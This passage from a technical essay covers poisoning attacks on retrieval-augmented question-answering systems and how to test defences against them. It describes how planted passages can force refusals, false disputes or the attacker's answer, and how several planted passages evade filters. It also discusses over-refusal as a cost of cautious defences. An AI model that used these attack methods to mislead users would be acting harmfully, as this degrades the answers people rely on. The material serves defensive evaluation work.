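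| Refuse if any two passages contradict each other | Refuses | Refuses if the program treats the claim as a contradiction |
| Drop "I don't know" replies, then require a margin above 1 | Answers, 9 to 1 | Answers, 9 to 0 |
| Answer from the largest consistent set | Answers from the nine honest passages | Answers if the program drops the passage; otherwise it may reach the final prompt |
| Hedge above a conflict threshold (EvidentialRAG's defaults, planted passage last) | Hedges | Answers if the passage counts as no evidence |

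Refusing on any contradiction is the worst choice, because a single planted passage can force a refusal no matter how many others agree. EvidentialRAG's rule has a similar weakness when the planted passage is combined last. If the program combines passages in order of search rank, the attacker needs only the lowest rank among the retrieved passages, which is probably the easiest to get.

The second and third rules work well here only if the program recognizes a non-answer. A soft-failure passage might make the model reply "Accounts of this differ", which RobustRAG's check for "I don't know" would miss. This does little harm in a vote, where it is one reply against nine. It could do more harm with the largest consistent set, because an NLI model may find no contradiction between "accounts differ" and "1963". The planted passage would then join the nine unpoisoned ones in the final prompt,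 where it can jam the model as before.

### Making forced refusals harder

A system can hedge only when more than k' passages support a rival answer, so that up to k' planted passages can't make a fact look disputed when the honest ones all agree. This works best as an addition to the margin rule. At k' = 2, the system would give a plain answer when the passages split 8 to 2, answer but mention the disagreement at 7 to 3, and hedge at 6 to 4. A passage that only claims "sources conflict" without naming a rival answer shouldn't count, because the system can compare the other passages directly.

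The minimum can hide a lone correct passage, such as the first report of a new chief executive, so it too needs an exception for sources trusted in advance. It also protects less when some honest passages are wrong, since one mistaken passage and two planted ones can meet it. These points follow from the counts, but how often they matter still has to be tested by experiment.

The system can also search again before refusing. Suppose the vote is 6 to 4, and a differently worded search finds eight new honest passages that split 6 to 2. The total is then 12 to 6, and the margin of 6 exceeds the two planted passages the designer allows for. If the attacker has also planted two passages in the new results, the total is 12 to 8. The designer then has to allow for four planted passages, and a margin of 4 isn't enough. Searching again therefore helps only if the attacker didn't prepare for the new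 wording. Rewording worked well against the original jamming attack, but against TabooRAG it helped on only one of three datasets, lowering forced refusals on MS MARCO from 68.5% to 43.8%.

The extra searches need a limit, and one or two seems reasonable. In the tests by Xie and colleagues, OpenAI's o4-mini gained the most accuracy from its first search and stopped improving after about seven, while its ability to refuse unanswerable questions kept getting worse as it searched more. The new passages should also go through the same separate reading and vote, since adding passages to a shared prompt did not help against the newer attacks.

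Finally, the system can log refusals, group similar questions, and flag any group that it used to answer and now doesn't. This is more useful than looking for sudden increases in the overall refusal rate, because a jamming document may affect only one question among thousands. Soft failures won't appear in a log of refusals, so the log should also record hedges, vote counts and the passages behind them. A reviewer can then remove one passage at a time and see whether the answer comes back. If the model read each passage separately, the reviewer only has to recount the votes, but if the passages shared a prompt, each removal needs a new model call. If removing one recently added passage brings the answer back, someone should read that passage before the system goes on refusing, though it may be a genuine correction.

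## Testing whether a cautious system is better

Attack success rate counts every refusal as a failed attack, so a system that always refuses gets a perfect score. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge* (2026) reviews a range of poisoning studies and finds none that reports the share of questions refused. Some report accuracy, which reflects refusals only indirectly.

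A low attack success rate can also mean that the system finds very little. Kumar, Nielson and colleagues (2026), in *RAGuard*, tested a filter that removes the passage whose absence most changes the model's answer or reduces its uncertainty, and reported an attack success rate of zero on Natural Questions. But with 10% of the documents poisoned, an ordinary keyword search with no defence also scored zero, and it found the right document for only 7% of the questions. The researchers say the keyword search's score reflects a limit of their attack, not a defence. Their main results don't include the share of questions answered correctly.

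Zero successes is also weaker evidence of robustness when there were few attempts. Each condition had between 33 and 190 questions that could be attacked. Zero successes in 190 attempts is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 1.6%, and zero in 33 with a rate of up to about 9%.

### Reading a risk-coverage curve

Testing a system that can refuse to answer requires measuring at least its coverage, the share of questions it answers, and its risk, the share of those answers that are wrong. If the system has a confidence score, such as the vote margin, it can refuse whenever the score is below a threshold. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) moves that threshold from 0 to 1 and calculates coverage and risk at each setting. Plotting risk against coverage gives a risk-coverage curve.

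If a system's confidence score is useful, risk falls as the system answers fewer questions. If risk stays flat, the system is withholding right and wrong answers at the same rate, so its caution doesn't make the remaining answers more accurate. In *Beyond Semantic Relevance* (2026), risk stayed flat for a standard relevance-scoring model on questions with biased evidence. The paper's own method, CoRM-RAG, got 52.6% of its answers right when it answered every question, 62.0% when it answered 80% of them, and 78.0% when it answered half.

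With a cost of c points per wrong answer, the average score per question is

coverage × (1 − (1 + c) × risk).

The table compares CoRM-RAG with an invented system that has a flat curve and is always right 60% of the time.

| Questions answered | Risk, CoRM-RAG | Risk, flat system | Score at c = 0.5, CoRM-RAG / flat | Score at c = 1, CoRM-RAG / flat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 47.4% | 40% | 0.29 / 0.40 | 0.05 / 0.20 |
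| 80% | 38.0% | 40% | 0.34 / 0.32 | 0.19 / 0.16 |
| 50% | 22.0% | 40% | 0.34 / 0.20 | 0.28 / 0.10 |

The curves cross, so neither system is better for every purpose. At c = 0.5, the best choice is to have the flat system answer every question. At c = 1, the best choice is to have CoRM-RAG answer half the questions. At c = 4, every setting in the table scores below zero, and CoRM-RAG would have to refuse more than half the questions to be worth using.

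A model that refuses because of its training or its prompt has no threshold to adjust, so it gives a single point instead of a curve. To compare such a model with a system that has a threshold, *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) adjusts the threshold until both answer the same share of questions, then compares their risks.

Papers often summarize the curve by the area under it, where lower is better. This can hide large differences between policies. The five policies that Setiawan tested had average areas between 0.430 and 0.452, although the share of questions they answered from good passages ranged from 33% to 92%. Comparing risk at the coverage the designer intends to use is more useful.

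Attacked and clean questions need separate curves. If attackers can produce confident wrong answers, risk on attacked questions may rise as the threshold goes up. A combined curve will barely show this rise when few of the questions are attacked.

### Four runs for each question

The totals with and without a defence can match even when the defence has changed many of the replies. To see these changes, Dahal and Xiong ran each question four times, using clean and poisoned passages, each with and without the defence. They kept the attacker's answer, the model and its settings the same in all four runs.

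The first step was to measure the share of replies that contained the attacker's answer. The net reduction, N, is how far the defence lowers that share under attack. The clean-side change, H, is how far the defence raises it on clean passages. The sum, N + H, is how much the defence shrinks the gap between the poisoned and clean shares.

The table gives the counts per 100 questions with one planted passage. The defences are RobustRAG's keyword aggregation and TrustRAG.

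| Dataset and defence | Clean, without → with defence | Poisoned, without → with defence | N | H | N + H |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, keywords | 17 → 7 | 60 → 60 | 0 | −10 | −10 |
| HotpotQA, TrustRAG | 17 → 29 | 60 → 60 | 0 | 12 | 12 |
| Natural Questions, keywords | 2 → 3 | 64 → 42 | 22 | 1 | 23 |
| Natural Questions, TrustRAG | 2 → 11 | 64 → 46 | 18 | 9 | 27 |

The sum alone is misleading. TrustRAG scores 12 on HotpotQA only because it added 12 mentions of the attacker's answer on clean passages. Keyword aggregation got a negative score because it removed 10 such mentions. On Natural Questions, TrustRAG has the better sum even though keyword aggregation has the better N and H. Dahal and Xiong therefore report all three figures along with the rate under attack.

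On HotpotQA, TrustRAG removed the attacker's answer from 20 replies and introduced it into 20 others, so its N is zero. The 95% confidence interval for N runs from −12 to 13 points, so 100 questions are too few to rule out a moderate benefit or harm. If the same share of replies changed in a test of 1,000 independent questions, the margin would shrink to about 4 points either way.

### Mentioning, endorsing and hedging

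A reply can contain the attacker's answer without accepting it. Dahal and Xiong read the 40 changed replies and confirmed 16 of the 20 preventions but only 6 of the 20 introductions. In the other 14, the defended system mentioned the attacker's answer while questioning or rejecting the planted evidence.

GPT-4o-mini judged that 35 HotpotQA replies endorsed the attacker's answer without a defence and 11 did with TrustRAG, while string matching counted 60 both times. The judge was unsure about 9 undefended and 10 defended replies, but even if all 10 had endorsed the false answer and none of the 9 had, the number would still have fallen from 35 to 21. The manual review accounts for a net fall of only 10. The rest of the fall probably came from questions whose replies mentioned the attacker's answer in both runs but endorsed it only without the defence.

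The scoring method also changed which defence looked better. On Natural Questions, string matching found the attacker's answer in 46 replies with TrustRAG and 42 with keyword aggregation, but 7 replies with TrustRAG and 20 with keyword aggregation were judged to endorse that answer.

String matching penalises hedged answers. Suppose an attacker wants a system to say that 12 people died in a fire, and the system replies, "The death toll was probably 19, though one report gave 12." A program that searches for "12" counts this as a successful attack. If the program searches for "19" as well, it also counts the same reply as correct.

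Two hypothetical systems each answer 40 of 100 attacked questions correctly. On the other 60, the first gives the attacker's answer, while the second hedges by naming both the right answer and the attacker's. String matching gives both an attack success rate of 60%. Under the scoring used earlier, where a wrong answer loses 4 points and a hedge that includes the right answer earns 0.4, the first system scores −200 and the second scores 64.

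A better test gives each reply one of five labels: a right answer, a wrong answer, a hedge that includes the right answer, a hedge that leaves it out, or a refusal. The designer can then apply the chosen score for each label. The test should also record whether each wrong answer was the one the attacker wanted. Comparing the four runs shows which hedges the attack caused, because the system answered the same question plainly when it was given clean passages. Identifying these hedges matters if the attacker only wanted to make a settled fact look disputed.

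String matching is less of a problem when every system gives short answers. Dekel and colleagues used string matching for their main tests of sparse attention, and a model acting as judge gave the same overall pattern. But TrustRAG's replies to clean questions had a median length of 170.5 words, long enough to mention an answer and reject it.

GPT-4o-mini, the model used as judge, was less reliable on correctness than on endorsement. Its correctness labels matched the researchers' on only 50 of the 68 replies that both labelled definitively. It marked 29 of TrustRAG's 200 replies to clean HotpotQA questions as correct and left 147 undecided, so the true number correct could be anywhere from 29 to 176. TrustRAG may have reduced endorsement partly by giving vague replies, but these results don't show whether it did.

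The test program should save complete replies so that someone can score them again. An early version of Dahal and Xiong's program kept only the first line of each reply from keyword aggregation. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, it found the attacker's answer in 23 replies, but when they recovered the full text, the count was 60. Without the correction, keyword aggregation would have appeared to stop 37 attacks when it had no net effect.

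### One planted passage or five

The number of planted passages can greatly affect how well a detector works. Dahal and Xiong tested detectors that refuse to answer when the retrieval scores, which measure how well each passage matches the question, form an unusual pattern. They set the threshold so that a detector would refuse about 1% of clean questions. On HotpotQA with one planted passage, a detector that looked for a gap between the scores caught 59 of the 60 replies that contained the attacker's answer. With five planted passages, it caught none of the 96.

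This is probably because a single planted passage matches the question much better than the genuine ones, which creates a gap in the scores. When all five retrieved passages are planted, their scores are similar and the gap disappears. Even with a threshold that wrongly refused about 20% of clean questions, none of the six detectors caught more than 4 of the 96.

TrustRAG showed the opposite pattern. Measured by string matching, it made no net difference on HotpotQA with one planted passage, but with five it lowered the count from 96 to 32. Its filter looks for passages that are similar to each other, so it has more to find when several are planted. A test would therefore favour the detector if it used only one planted passage and TrustRAG if it used only five.

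Dahal and Xiong also checked whether the planted passages had to work together by rerunning the model with one planted passage kept at a time. On HotpotQA, a single passage was enough to produce the attacker's answer in 57 of the 60 cases with one planted passage and in all 96 with five. This is a problem for the filter in RAGuard, which compares replies with one passage removed at a time. If five planted passages are each sufficient, removing any one of them doesn't change the reply. Kumar and colleagues acknowledge this weakness but tested no more than one planted passage per question.

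An attack can also depend on genuine evidence. In the earlier question about where a film's director was born, an attacker could plant a passage with a false birthplace that misleads the model only when a genuine passage names the director. Dahal and Xiong call this split knowledge. They test for it by running the model with both passages, with each one alone, and with neither, leaving the other retrieved passages in place.

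Llama 3 8B's replies contained the attacker's answer for 27 of 311 HotpotQA questions. Only 7 of these passed the strict test, which requires the answer to appear with both passages and in none of the other three runs. In 17 of the 27, the planted passage was enough by itself. With a second retriever, 2 cases passed the strict test, and with a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, none did. The attack seems to succeed rarely in this form, partly because the search returned both passages for only 149 of the 311 questions. It is still a useful test for multi-hop question-answering systems, since a filter that judges each passage alone may flag neither.

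All these results come from adapted versions of the original defences. The main tests used 100 questions per dataset, and each group of ten questions shared planted passages, so the questions weren't fully independent. The results are more useful for deciding how to test a defence than for choosing one.

### How common must misleading passages be?

Caution usually costs something on clean questions and gains something on misleading ones. Let L be the average number of points that a defence loses on a clean question, and G the average number it gains on a misleading one. The defence pays when the share of misleading questions is above

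L/(L + G).

GRAB-RAG provides figures for one defence, the closed-book comparison. Relative to the refusal instruction alone, the comparison cut the share of misleading questions answered by 28.3 percentage points and lost half the correct answers on good passages. At a penalty of 4 points per error, G is 1.13. If a system would otherwise answer 60% of clean questions correctly, L is 0.30 and the break-even share is 21%.

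Setiawan's figures imply that the models answered only about 46% of clean questions correctly by exact match. L is then 0.23, and the break-even share is 17%.

That estimate leaves out the wrong answers that the check removes on questions with good passages. Out of 100 such questions, the models answered 79 with the refusal instruction and 33 with the check. By exact match, roughly half of the 46 answers removed were right. Losing about 23 right answers lowers the score by 23 points, but removing about 23 wrong ones avoids a loss of 92, so the check would raise the score even if no passages were misleading.

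Exact match overstates how well the check works, because it marks correct answers as wrong when they are worded differently. Of the answers marked wrong that the refusal instruction removed in Setiawan's tests, only 35% had no word in common with the reference answer. The table shows how the break-even share changes if that proportion holds here, and how it changes if every removed answer was right.

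| Scoring of the 46 removed answers | Right | Wrong | Effect per 100 clean questions | Break-even share of misleading questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, ignoring the wrong answers | 23 | Not counted | −23 points | 17% |
| Exact match, counting the wrong answers | 23 | 23 | +69 points | 0% |
| Any shared word makes an answer right | 38 | 8 | −6 points | About 5% |
| All answers right | 46 | 0 | −46 points | 29% |

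Changing only the scoring rule moves the result from 0% to 29%. A designer should therefore have someone check a sample of the answers the defence removed before arguing about how common attacks are. With a penalty of 4 points per error, refusing those answers improves the score even without an attack if more than a fifth of them are wrong.

The estimate also assumes that every clean question comes with five good passages. With noisier passages, the check refuses even more of the questions that the models could answer. The estimate ignores attackers who plant passages to make the check refuse. However, the share of misleading questions includes honest errors as well as attacks, so it may be higher than the attack rate. Nobody knows the exact share for a live system, but the designer only has to judge whether it is above or below the break-even point.

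### A checklist for the test

1. Attack the defence itself. Give the attacker the prompt, the thresholds and several attempts, and include attacks that aim for a refusal or a false dispute. Kim, Lee and Koo (2025), in *Rescuing the Unpoisoned*, tested their filter for similar passages, RAGDefender, against attackers who made the planted texts less alike, swapped in synonyms or rephrased them. Attack success stayed between 5% and 15%, though they left stronger attacks to later work. *Cordon-MAS* also tests planted documents that corroborate one another.

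2. Try several values of k'. For a system with ten passages that allows for two planted ones, test zero, one, two, three and five. The last two go beyond what the system promises to withstand, but they show whether it then refuses or confidently gives the attacker's answer.

3. Include copied sources, both honest and planted. In the Natural Questions tests by Kim and colleagues, each question had one passage with the right answer and four irrelevant ones. Honest passages therefore never formed a group that agreed. Six newspapers that carry the same agency report might look like an attack to a filter that removes similar texts.

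4. Add ambiguous questions and facts that have changed. A system that gives only one of two valid answers, or rejects the first report of a new chief executive, can do well on ordinary trivia and still fail here.

5. Measure accuracy on clean questions. *Cordon-MAS* reports the share of clean questions that the system answers, but that measure would count wrong answers too.

6. Count false refusals on questions that the undefended system answered correctly, and do so separately for clean, noisy and poisoned passages. Count unnecessary hedges on the same questions.

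7. Time the whole reply, including slow cases. Kim and colleagues report an average of 0.77 seconds for RAGDefender and 9.55 for RobustRAG. But RAGDefender's time was almost the same for all six language models, so it probably leaves out the time the model takes to write the reply. The RAGuard filter needs six model calls for five passages, which can run partly in parallel but still cost money.

8. Use the model that will answer real users, and repeat the test when it changes. Most of these experiments used models from 2024 or earlier. Newer models may also have seen the public test questions in training, so at least some questions should be new, with answers that the model can't already know.
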